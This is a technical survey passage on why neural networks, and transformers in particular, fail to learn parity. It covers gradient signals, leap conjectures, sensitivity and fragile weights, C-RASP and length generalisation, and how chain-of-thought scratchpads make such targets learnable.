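So far the target has been a random member of a large family. A random start extends the result to individual targets by symmetry. If the starting distribution is symmetric across input positions, a network that fails on the parity of a typical set of 15 positions out of 30 must fail equally on any particular set of that size. This argument does not extend to the parity of all d bits, because there is only one such function. Networks fail on it in practice too, even though its cross-predictability is 1 and a statistical query learner can output it without making any queries.

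Shoshani and Shamir explained this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and Gaussian starting weights. They proved that gradient descent with random noise fails on every fixed parity of large enough size k. The correlation between the network's output and the parity stays below e^(−k/18) unless the number of steps or some other parameter is exponential in k. This proof uses a simplified loss, the negative of the product of output and label. For the squared loss, they have a proof only for a single neuron.

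The proof bounds the correlation between the parity and the neuron's on/off pattern (whether its weighted sum is positive), because this correlation controls the gradient. For Gaussian weights, the mean squared correlation is less than 6e^(−k/4), so for k = 100 the typical correlation is below 0.00001. When all the weights have the same magnitude, the correlation can be on the order of 1/√k, or about 0.1 for k = 100.

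The constants in the theorem are far from what experiments show. For 1,000 neurons, 2,000 bits, noise of size 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the theorem covers only parities of at least 1,161 bits.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, showed that equal magnitudes really do make the full parity learnable. They started each first-layer weight at +1 or −1 at random. If w·x is a neuron's weighted sum, then (d − w·x)/2 counts the positions where the input and the weights differ, and

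x₁x₂…x_d = (w₁w₂…w_d) · (−1)^((d − w·x)/2)

The sum that each neuron receives therefore determines the parity, up to a sign that is the same for all inputs, so only the output layer still has to be trained. With a capped version of ReLU, on the order of d² neurons are enough for one full-gradient step to produce the right answer on every input. The same kind of network with Gaussian weights needs exponentially many steps under noisy gradient descent with the simplified loss.

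Training from ±1 weights still works after adding Gaussian noise of size up to the order of 1/d, but fails when the noise is above some constant size. It is not known whether training works between these two sizes. Starting from ±1 weights also works when the parity leaves out a fixed number of bits, but not when it uses only half the bits. For parities of half the bits, large-batch training with limited precision fails from every starting distribution that stays the same when the input positions are reordered.

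### Sparse parities and hidden progress

If S contains only a few positions, ordinary networks do learn parities. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network, including MLPs with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons, on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They varied the loss, the starting distribution and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024 fresh examples per step. Every combination had a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Some runs also succeeded on three bits out of 50, the problem with 19,600 candidates.

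In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues argue that SGD was not searching at random for the right set, even though a random search would produce a similar error curve. A random search over 19,600 candidate sets would succeed within the first 196 guesses about 1% of the time, but in a million training runs on parity, none finished much earlier than the median. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and little on which examples the run drew. Extra width stopped helping beyond some point, whereas under random search it would work like running more searches in parallel.

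The gradient is larger in magnitude for the weights on positions in S from the start. The simplest case is a single ReLU neuron with all weights equal to 1. The gradient for weight i is then, up to sign, the correlation between the neuron's on/off pattern and the product of xᵢ with the parity. This product has k − 1 bits if i is in S, because the two copies of xᵢ cancel, and k + 1 bits otherwise. The on/off pattern is the majority function of the inputs, which correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

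With five bits, majority has a correlation of 3/8 with each single bit and −1/8 with each product of three bits. If the target is x₁x₂, one step under the simplified loss raises the weights on x₁ and x₂ by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. The neuron can't compute the parity by itself and its predictions are still useless, but its weights now distinguish x₁ and x₂ from the other bits. For larger d, the difference shrinks in proportion to d^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples.

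Barak and colleagues looked for this progress in networks whose loss was still flat. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily throughout the plateau, but this measure behaved differently when they trained on random labels. They also measured the difference between relevant and irrelevant positions directly, and it was close to what the majority calculation predicts.

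The theorem for MLPs requires a special ±1 initialization, an even number of relevant bits, and batches on the order of dᵏ examples, but the experiments also succeeded with Gaussian initializations and with batches of one example. Training time in the experiments at first grew as a power of d, but the exponent increased on larger problems, so the good scaling seen on small problems may not continue.

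### Staircases and leaps

A target that contains simpler terms as well as a product can be much easier to learn than the product alone. Any function of ±1 bits is a weighted sum of products of the bits, and these products are its terms. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied targets that depend on a few unknown bits out of d. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each contains at most one bit that has not appeared in earlier terms.

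Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) generalised the merged-staircase property to the leap in *SGD learning on neural networks*. A target's leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. Targets with the merged-staircase property are those with a leap of at most 1.

In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term adds one new variable, so the leap is 1. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the second term adds two new variables, and reversing the order would make the first term add three, so the leap is 2. The single product x₁x₂x₃ adds all three, so its leap is 3.

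The 2023 paper conjectures that a fully connected network needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps of SGD to learn a function, with one fresh example per step. Each step takes time proportional to d for each neuron, so the total time per neuron would be about d^max(leap, 2).

| Target | Leap | Conjectured steps | Conjectured time | Examples for any linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | d² | at least on the order of d³ |
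| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | d² | at least on the order of d³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | d³ | at least on the order of d³ |

The step counts and times leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With 1,000 input bits, the first two targets would take on the order of a thousand steps, and the third would take on the order of a million. The easier terms do not help a linear method, which adjusts only the weights on a fixed list of features.

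The gradient at the start explains the difference. A term with k variables produces a signal of about d^(−(k−1)/2) on those variables, the same quantity as in the majority calculation. For x₁ the signal doesn't shrink with d, so the network finds the first variable quickly. Once its neurons respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a strong signal on x₂, and then x₁x₂x₃ does so on x₃. The lone product offers no such first step, and the network has to find three variables from a signal of about 1/d. (Between discoveries the loss can stay flat near a saddle point, which a later section takes up.)

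Only part of this is proved. A theorem in the 2022 paper covers very wide two-layer networks whose output is an average over many neurons, trained by SGD using each example once. For these networks, a leap of 1 is necessary for learning with a number of examples proportional to d. It is also sufficient, except for a negligible set of coefficients. The theorem therefore separates the first target from the other two. This is consistent with the table, because x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ may need only a logarithmic factor more examples.

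The full conjecture covers deeper networks and both ±1 and Gaussian inputs. The 2023 paper proves a version for two-layer networks and certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time. It also proves lower bounds for learners that can only measure correlations with the label. These bounds grow as a power of d, with the exponent set by the leap. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues cite a later proof that gradient methods on a two-layer network need at most about d^(k−1) examples to learn the parity of k bits, which agrees with the last row.

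The parity of two bits, XOR, has a leap of 2 and should therefore need close to d examples. Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that d times a power of log d examples are enough for a ReLU network. Unlike most proofs in this area, hers covers standard minibatch SGD that trains both layers together. At first the weights are small, and many neurons start to learn the two relevant bits almost independently of one another. Only a few need to succeed, because their output weights grow along with their input weights until these neurons dominate the output.

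### Using the same examples twice

The leap results assume that SGD sees each example once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that a second step on the same batch is enough to overcome the leap limits for a much broader class of targets than the staircases, though some symmetric functions remain difficult. Gradient descent on a repeated batch can also do better than one-pass SGD that sees more examples.

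Repetition helps because the first step adds a multiple of each example's label to the weights. When training repeats an example, the inputs to the network's neurons already depend on its label, so the second gradient can contain the label's square and higher powers. For example, the target might be y = z³ − 3z, where z is a Gaussian variable along some unknown direction. The label has no correlation with z or z², so a single pass starts with a weak signal. But y² does correlate with z², and a second step on the same examples can use that correlation.

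Parity gains nothing in this way, because its label is always +1 or −1, and any function of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. Repetition can still reduce the number of different examples that a network needs. Barak and colleagues found that MLPs trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, learned sparse parities from far fewer than dᵏ examples when they trained on them repeatedly. The networks first fitted the training set and began to generalise only much later. The 2023 leap paper conjectures that the smallest number of examples that can suffice under reuse is about d^max(leap/2, 1). For x₁x₂x₃ on 1,000 bits, that would be about 30,000 examples, compared with a million in a single pass.

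## Why do transformers miss algorithms that fit in their weights?

The gradient argument in the previous section applies to every architecture. Transformers have a further difficulty with parity because attention averages over its inputs. A small transformer can still compute the parity of strings of any length, using weights that Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*.

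### A hand-built parity network

Their network has two layers and places an extra token at position 0, before the bits. In the first layer, attention weights all n positions equally, so every position receives the average k/n, where k is the number of ones. The MLP then marks the position whose number i equals k, using

ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1)

This is 1 when i = k and 0 at every other position. The network computes this value divided by n. For the string 01101, it marks position 3. The second layer has one head that attends more to odd positions and another that attends more to even ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position, and therefore k, is odd.

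The network classified every test string correctly at lengths up to 1,000, but its confidence falls as strings get longer. When n is even, the final signal is ±2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant chosen by the designer. With c = 1 and n = 100, the network assigns a probability of about 0.50004 to "odd" when a string has an odd number of ones.

Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, can amplify such faint signals. It takes the list of numbers v at one position and computes

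(v − mean(v)) / √(variance(v) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0, the pair (0.00015, −0.00015) becomes (1, −1), and the reversed pair becomes (−1, 1). Chiang and Cholak used this to make the network as confident as they liked. Signals amplified in this way are easy to spoil, however. If a slight change in the weights adds 0.001 to the first number, both pairs become (1, −1), and the network can no longer tell odd from even.

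When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity, none learned it.

### Sensitivity

Parity is difficult for transformers because flipping any single bit of any input changes the output. A function's sensitivity on an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of a given length.

Changing any bit changes the parity, so parity on n bits has an average sensitivity of n. The function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Majority lies between them. When n is odd, a string has nonzero sensitivity only if the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by one, in which case changing any bit that has the more common value changes the result. With three bits, six strings have a sensitivity of 2 and the other two have 0, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. Majority's average sensitivity grows in proportion to √n.

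| Function of 101 bits | Sensitivity of individual strings | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 for every string | 101 |
| Majority | 51 for about 16% of strings, 0 for the rest | about 8 |
| First bit | 1 for every string | 1 |

### Why sensitive functions need fragile weights

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer can only be highly sensitive on long inputs if its weights are fragile. When attention is spread over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to turn each of these small changes into a complete reversal of its output. It needs large weights, or a layer norm that divides by very small numbers, which Hahn and Rofin call blowup. Their first theorem describes the trade-off:

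C · (average squared blowup) ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n log n) − H/n

Here C increases with the size of the weights, and H is the number of attention heads. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly as √n, so the weights or the blowup must grow with input length. The right-hand side doesn't grow for majority or first bit.

Their second theorem is about what happens when all the weights change slightly at random. Sharpness is the average squared change in the output after a random change of total size ρ. Adding random amounts to the weights usually makes the numbers entering layer norm less nearly equal, so the blowup falls and the sensitivity falls with it. Hahn and Rofin showed that for a network with outputs of ±1, sharpness on very long inputs is at least

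(average sensitivity)/n − a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width

however small ρ is. For parity this is close to 1, which is also the mean squared error of a network that answers 0 to everything. For majority and first bit, it gives no useful bound, since their average sensitivity divided by n tends to zero.

The theorem fixes the size of the change before taking the limit of long inputs, so it doesn't give the length at which a given network becomes fragile. It also covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, whereas in most language models a position can attend only to earlier ones.

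Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on short inputs, from 4 to 30 bits. Among the runs that succeeded, sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. For majority and first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped as the loss dropped.

They also tested whether the preference for low sensitivity affects a network's outputs on unseen inputs. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labelled by a random function, and recorded the outputs on all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones. New transformers trained on every output of a learned function also ended in flatter regions than those trained on every output of the true function.

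These results concern the shape of the loss, and Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that they have proved nothing about the path of training. The link to training depends on gradient descent favouring flat regions, for which they cite other work. Layer norm may not be the only source of sharpness. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points to the MLP, which has to produce a highly curved function, one that swings up and down as the count of ones rises.

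### The sensitivity profile

Most strings have zero sensitivity under majority and none do under first bit, but average sensitivity doesn't show this difference. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the whole sensitivity profile, which lists how many strings of each length have sensitivity 0, 1, 2 and so on.

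Under one definition, a transformer computes a function only if its output stays above some fixed margin for one answer and below minus that margin for the other. Chiang and Cholak's network without layer norm fails this requirement on long strings.

The main theorem assumes that the layer-norm constant ε is 0 and that the weights are drawn uniformly from a bounded region. (A version for certain Gaussian distributions also holds.) With probability 1, a transformer with L layers and D numbers at each position then has at least

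n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of zero sensitivity at every sufficiently large length n.

The proof starts with a single string. Layer norm amplifies strongly only when all D numbers at a position are almost equal. This requires D − 1 approximate equalities, and the chance that they all hold to within a small distance r shrinks as r^(D−1). A random network therefore almost certainly has moderate blowup on any given long string, so no single flip can move its output across the margin. The chance of an exception falls so fast with length that it stays small even when summed over many strings. The sum over all lengths is finite, so exceptions occur at only finitely many lengths.

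Almost no setting of the weights therefore computes a function with fewer zero-sensitivity strings than this on all long inputs. Parity, sparse parities and first bit have no such strings, so the set of weights that compute them at unlimited lengths has measure zero, like a line in a plane.

First bit is excluded, even though a head only has to look at one position, because fixed weights give that position a fixed advantage in attention score while the number of other positions grows with the length of the string. If the first position's score is 5 higher than each of the others, it receives 60% of the attention among 100 positions but only 1.5% among 10,000. Chiang and Cholak fix this by multiplying the scores by log n, where n is the length of the string, so that the advantage grows too.

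Majority has exponentially many zero-sensitivity strings, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it occupies a region of positive volume. They haven't proved this, because the theorem shows only that having too few such strings makes a function rare. It is not known whether having many makes a function common or learnable.

The results also depend on ε. If ε is positive, blowup is bounded, and flipping one input bit changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. Kövér and colleagues show that no transformer can then compute a non-constant function with a fixed margin on arbitrarily long inputs, which rules out both majority and first bit. Chiang and Cholak note that every implementation they know of uses a positive ε, so the contrast between majority and first bit applies only to an idealised transformer with ε = 0.

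The bias toward low sensitivity doesn't arise simply because low-sensitivity functions are more numerous. If a coin toss decides each string's output, only one string has zero sensitivity on average, and there is about a 37% chance that none do. But when Kövér and colleagues tested randomly drawn transformers on 100-bit strings, the vast majority of strings had sensitivity at or near zero under all four starting distributions they tried.

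### Does zero volume mean unlearnable?

Kövér and colleagues call functions such as parity and first bit "provably unlearnable". This claim is stronger than the theorem, which is about random weights and inputs of unlimited length.

If a network computes a function at a fixed length with some margin for error, nearby weights compute it too, so the function occupies a positive volume. Only the weights that stay correct as the length grows without limit have zero volume, and no practical task requires unlimited length. The bound can also apply only to long inputs. A network with 4,096 numbers at each position and 32 layers, the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B, would need about n⁵⁹ zero-sensitivity strings, which is more than the total number of strings for lengths up to about 535 bits.

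Training also moves the weights away from where they started. Gradient descent on the loss (w − 1)² approaches w = 1 from any start if the learning rate is small enough, even though that single point has zero volume. Getting close to a solution is enough unless the weights near it fail. Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that nearby weights do fail for parity on very long inputs, but it gives no such result for first bit.

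To connect random weights with trained ones, Kövér and colleagues point out that a Bayesian learner, which starts from the random distribution and conditions on the data, never gives any probability to a set of measure zero. They accept that training isn't exactly Bayesian inference, but cite theoretical work that links generalisation to volume. (A later section examines how closely training resembles this kind of sampling.)

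Their experiments show that the theorem doesn't reliably predict what transformers learn on strings of moderate length. They trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits, and every model learned majority and first bit perfectly, but they failed on parity. The theorem can't explain this difference because it doesn't distinguish parity from first bit, whereas average sensitivity separates them correctly. Even so, the failure on parity is weak evidence for an explanation specific to transformers, because by the gradient argument other architectures should also struggle with 100-bit parity.

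### Length generalisation as a test of the algorithm

Researchers can learn something about a network's algorithm by training it on short strings and testing it on longer ones. Success on the longer strings is called length generalisation. Suppose a network computes parity by counting the ones and looking up in a table whether that count is odd. A table with 51 entries covers all strings of up to 50 bits, but it has no entry for a count of 70. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* cites earlier work describing a shortcut of this kind, in which the MLP memorises which counts are odd. A recurrent network can instead store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a 1, which works at any length. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks learn parity easily and generalise to longer strings.

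The test is imperfect because two different algorithms can both work on longer strings, and a network with a sensible algorithm can still fail on them. For example, Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained to return the first bit sometimes failed on longer strings because of the diluted attention described above.

RASP is a small programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out, and RASP-L is a restricted version of it. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to work on inputs longer than those they were trained on when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The restriction is needed because unrestricted RASP has a simple program for parity, as Hahn and Rofin show. They also remark that researchers do not understand well what RASP-L can express.

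In C-RASP, a more formal successor, a program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, compare sums of such counts, and use the results as conditions for further counting. Majority needs only one comparison, between the number of ones and the number of zeros. Parity has no C-RASP program, because comparing counts shows which is larger but not whether a count is odd. As the theory predicts, transformers generalize to longer strings on majority but not on parity.

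Success on some tasks depends on how the network represents positions. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) shows that C-RASP programs can recognise strings with an even number of a's and no other symbols only if they can use periodic information about positions. With that information, a program just has to check whether the last position is even.

That paper also proves that transformers will generalise to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program, but the proof assumes an idealised learner instead of SGD. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this idealisation as a sequence of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, with a selection rule under which they converge to one underlying algorithm. The argument that transformers fail on tasks outside C-RASP is less rigorous.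 *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that a transformer would need more or larger weights as inputs get longer, so failure is likely if training prefers simpler solutions. It also reports that in experiments with SGD, C-RASP largely predicted how performance on longer inputs varied across many algorithmic tasks.

### Two similar languages

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out exactly which regular languages have C-RASP programs. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise. Their method can determine whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program, in time polynomial in the size of an algebraic description of the language.

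Yang and colleagues trained transformers on two languages. One contains all strings made by joining blocks of ab and bbaa, and the other uses blocks of ab and aabb. The training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the test strings had up to 150. Performance on the longer strings differed sharply between the two languages, although the machines that recognise them are very similar.

A program can recognise the first language by counting. Let h be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. A block ab takes h from 0 to 1 and back, and a block bbaa takes it from 0 to −1, −2, −1 and back to 0. The program checks that h stays between −2 and 1 and ends at 0. It also has to reject strings such as ba, which turn back at −1, so it counts the b's that bring h to −1 and the b's that bring h to −2. In a valid string, these two counts are equal whenever h is 0 or −2. In ba, they are 1 and 0 when h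 returns to 0.

The corresponding check doesn't work for the second language. The block ab raises h only to 1, while aabb raises it to 1 and then 2, so the two counts can differ by any amount in a valid string. The network would have to store how h last reached 1. C-RASP can't express the simplest form of such memory, a flip-flop that stores the most recently written value, and transformers make persistent errors on flip-flop tasks.

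Yang and colleagues found that, across a broad set of regular languages, membership in C-RASP predicted length generalisation better than earlier classifications did. But knowing that a language is in C-RASP isn't enough to work out how long the training strings must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP programs in general. This makes it harder for the theory to explain why transformers in experiments often generalise to longer strings after training on quite short ones. Bounds exist for restricted versions of C-RASP. For a finite-precision version, the required length can grow exponentially, but the paper shows that it is only polynomial if the strings are first compressed.

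### When the simpler function is the wrong one

A bias toward simple, low-sensitivity functions should help when the data are noisy, because it makes a network less likely to fit the noise. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They randomly flipped input bits in the training data but kept the label of each original string, then used clean inputs to test whether the networks had learned the true function.

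Transformers and LSTMs both reliably learned the majority of 3 or 5 relevant bits among 20 to 50 when there was no noise. With modest noise, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. On the parity of 4 bits out of 20, most runs of both architectures failed when there was noise, but transformers succeeded more often.

These functions are unusual because the best way to predict the label from noisy bits is to apply the true function to them. For most functions, the best predictor under noise is a different function. One example is a target that outputs 1 only when two bits are both 1. If each bit flips with probability 0.3, then even when both noisy bits are 1, the chance that both original bits were 1 is 0.7² = 0.49, so the best prediction is always 0. A network that minimises its loss on noisy data will learn to output 0 for every input.

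Peters and colleagues found the same problem with 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 relevant bits. Transformers predicted noisy validation data almost as well as possible, but usually failed to learn the true function. In every case, the best predictor on the noisy data was no more sensitive than the true function. This result alone doesn't show a preference for simplicity, since the simpler function often also had a lower loss.

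To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues built a target for which a much less sensitive function had almost the same error on noisy data. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. LSTMs also failed to learn the target, but they memorised the training data instead. When a term that rewarded sensitivity was added to the loss, transformers could learn the target, but only when the term's strength was about right. This is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity can itself determine which function a transformer learns when two fit about equally well. The effect needs fairly high noise, and the experiments used only independent bit flips, so its importance for language data is unknown.

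*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with MLPs on parities of half the input bits. Having some wrong training labels affected the transformers less than the MLPs, which often fitted the errors. The MLPs did better on larger parities, especially with more data. With 10,000 training steps and no wrong labels, the MLPs reliably learned parities on 16-bit inputs from 8,000 examples, and on 22-bit inputs from 80,000.

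More data could make transformers less accurate. The table gives their accuracy on 18-bit inputs, first with 10,000 training steps and then with a number of steps proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Scaled steps: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
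| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformers did not fit their training data. With ten times as many steps they did, so they could learn the function, but slowly. Repeating examples seems to speed up training. Scaling the number of steps did not remove all of the slowdown on 22-bit inputs, where training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000.

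Paren also trained the networks on data where five small parities each predicted the label 60% of the time and a larger one always predicted it. MLPs and transformers both struggled to learn the larger parity from 8,000 examples. With fresh examples in every batch, the MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse.

The comparison is between whole training set-ups, not just architectures. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs, a lower learning rate, and extra regularisation. Paren chose the sizes so that both would succeed on some problems and fail on others, and does not present the results as a ranking.

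## What brings a hard algorithm within reach?

Paren's transformers could learn some parities only when they trained for longer, even though the function and architecture stayed the same. Whether training finds a function depends on the whole set-up, including the labels, the mix of examples and the number of neurons. Changing the labels or the examples can reduce the training that some targets need from exponential to polynomial.

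### Supervising the intermediate steps

Suppose each input has eight bits and the label is the parity of positions 2, 3, 5 and 8. A learner that sees only this label has to pick the right group from the 70 possible groups of four. It can't approach the answer gradually, because knowing any three bits still leaves odd and even equally likely.

Now suppose the training data also contain the running parity, meaning the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, and so on. For the input 11001010, this gives:

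| Entry | New position | Bit at that position | Running parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The network learns to write the last column one entry at a time, using the entries it has already written as input. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought or a scratchpad. Among inputs whose second entry is 1, the third entry is always the opposite of bit 5 and matches each of the other bits half the time, so the network can find position 5 by comparing single bits with the third entry. Four searches over eight positions replace one search over 70 groups of four. With 20 hidden positions out of 100, 20 searches over 100 positions replace one search over about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20.

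Across all inputs, the third entry matches bit 5 only half the time, so the comparison works only if the network also uses the second entry. Each entry after the first is the parity of two bits, which is a leap of 2. But a transformer writes the third entry from the position that holds the second entry, so it already has one of the two bits.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that labels of this kind can make an unlearnable task learnable. They arranged the labels as a tree. In the example, the network would first write the parity of positions 2 and 3, then that of 5 and 8, then the parity of those two results. With these labels, a simple recurrent network learns the parity of half of d bits in a number of updates polynomial in d, whereas full-gradient descent without them needs exponentially many. Their bound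 grows exponentially with the number of earlier tokens that each label depends on, but only polynomially with the length of the sequence. It therefore stays polynomial for the tree, where each label depends on two tokens, but becomes exponential in d when a single label depends on d/2 tokens.

The proof uses teacher forcing, in which the network sees the correct earlier labels during training instead of its own. At test time it relies on its own labels, so one mistake can lead to others. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates for the individual labels. For 128 hidden bits the tree has 127 labels, so an error rate of 0.01% per label gives at most a 1.27% chance of a wrong final answer.

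They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, to compute the parity of 16 hidden bits out of 32. The transformers learned this easily with intermediate labels, but without them had not learned it after more than two million steps.

The theorem extends to every function computable in polynomial time, as long as the training data include the output of each logic gate in a circuit for the function. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these functions from final answers alone, so a better optimiser could not replace the intermediate labels. But whoever writes those labels must already know an algorithm for the function. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels could help similarly.

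### Extra computation or extra supervision?

A chain of thought gives a network more computation as well as more labels. An experiment in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) helps to separate the two. Kim and Suzuki trained one-layer transformers to compute the parity of 8, 16 or 32 hidden positions in a 64-bit input. One version applied the network repeatedly to its own output, which gave it enough steps to compute every intermediate parity, but its loss counted only the final answer, and it failed completely.

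When the network had to work from its own earlier entries, adding the intermediate parities to the loss was not enough to solve the task. With 32 hidden positions, its intermediate entries improved, but its final answer stayed at chance because that answer depends on every earlier level being right. The network solved the task with teacher forcing, and also without it when a filter blanked out each level until the previous level gave informative results.

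In theory, one gradient step is enough with teacher forcing and slightly more than d² examples. The version with the filter needs log₂ k steps for k hidden bits, or five when k is 32. These theorems rely on a network built for the task, with a fixed function φ that satisfies φ((a + b)/2) = ab for bits written as ±1. The network can therefore already multiply two bits, and training only has to find which two positions to attend to. The attention weights also start at zero instead of random values.

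*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary transformers based on GPT-2, using chains of thought that spelled out the running parity. With 100 input bits, a network with one layer and one head learned parities of 20 to 100 hidden bits from these chains. Without them, the limit of ten million training examples was not enough once there were four hidden bits. In the network trained with chains, each entry in the chain attended mainly to the one input position it needed.

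A theorem for a simplified transformer compares how many examples training needs with and without the running parity. With it, about n examples are enough for n input bits, up to logarithmic factors. Without it, training that passes over the data a fixed number of times needs a number of examples exponential in k, the size of the hidden set. This lower bound applies to networks with too little memory to store the examples needed to identify that set.

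Many passes over a small dataset can partly replace the chain of thought. For 6 hidden bits out of 20, most of Wen and colleagues' transformers reached perfect accuracy after up to 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible inputs. With chains of thought, five passes were enough. In a separate comparison without chains, a transformer learned from 50,000 examples but failed on a million, much like Paren's transformers. Kim and Suzuki's analysis suggests a possible reason. Different parities have zero correlation over all inputs, but on n random examples their correlation is typically about 1/√n, so less of the signal cancels on a small dataset. Neither paper shows that this explains the experiment.

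Evidence from language models is less direct. Wen and colleagues measured attention in Qwen2-7B on school mathematics problems and found that it was more concentrated when the text included worked solutions. Attention was even more concentrated in a version of the model trained further on mathematics. These results fit their account of parity, but do not show that concentrated attention made the mathematics easier to learn.

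### The globality barrier

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed globality as a measure of which targets need such help. A task's globality is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the counts of each token in the whole input, provide usable information about the answer. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than some inverse power of the input length n. The counts don't add to the globality because a transformer can easily compute them by averaging over its input. The parity of k hidden bits, with k at most n/2, has globality k.

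Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph that is either one cycle of 2n vertices or two separate cycles of n, and the network must say whether two given vertices are connected. Any n − 1 edges have the same distribution in both cases, so the globality is at least n. The training time of GPT-2-style transformers grew roughly exponentially with n. A model with 10 million weights failed when n was 7 or more, even after 100,000 training steps, each using 512 new examples.

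The graph has to be a cycle because other graphs allow shortcuts. On random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps, but it seems to have predicted the answer from features such as the number of edges at a vertex.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task if and only if the task's globality stays constant as inputs grow. They proved the "only if" half for a variant of the cycle task with either one long cycle or three short ones. The argument about large families of targets doesn't apply directly to the cycle task, which is a single distribution.

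The positive half of the conjecture is harder to reconcile with experiments. The token counts determine the parity of all n bits, so this task is easy by the globality measure. Yet transformers failed on it in experiments by Chiang and Cholak and by Kövér and colleagues. These failures don't refute the conjecture, which allows any polynomial amount of training, but they show that low globality doesn't guarantee success with an ordinary amount.

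### Which scratchpads help

A scratchpad can get past the barrier if each entry depends on only a few earlier tokens. The running parity reduces the globality of parity to 2. For the cycle task, the network can start at one vertex and list its successors until it reaches the other vertex or returns to the start, which reduces the globality to 3. Abbe and colleagues compared three formats:

| Scratchpad | Training signal | Result |
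|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Final answer only; the network may write whatever it likes | Provably fails on the three-cycle variant |
| Educated | Every step, with all earlier steps visible | Learns the cycle task, but fails when the path is longer than in training |
| Inductive | Every step, with only the question and the latest step visible | Learns the cycle task and handles longer paths |

Networks using the educated and inductive formats were trained on graphs where the path had 6 steps and tested on graphs of the same size where it had 12. Both formats contain the correct procedure. But the educated format leaves every earlier step visible, so the network can learn rules that depend on how many steps it has written. The inductive format hides the old steps, so the network has to learn one update rule and apply it repeatedly, as a recurrent network does.

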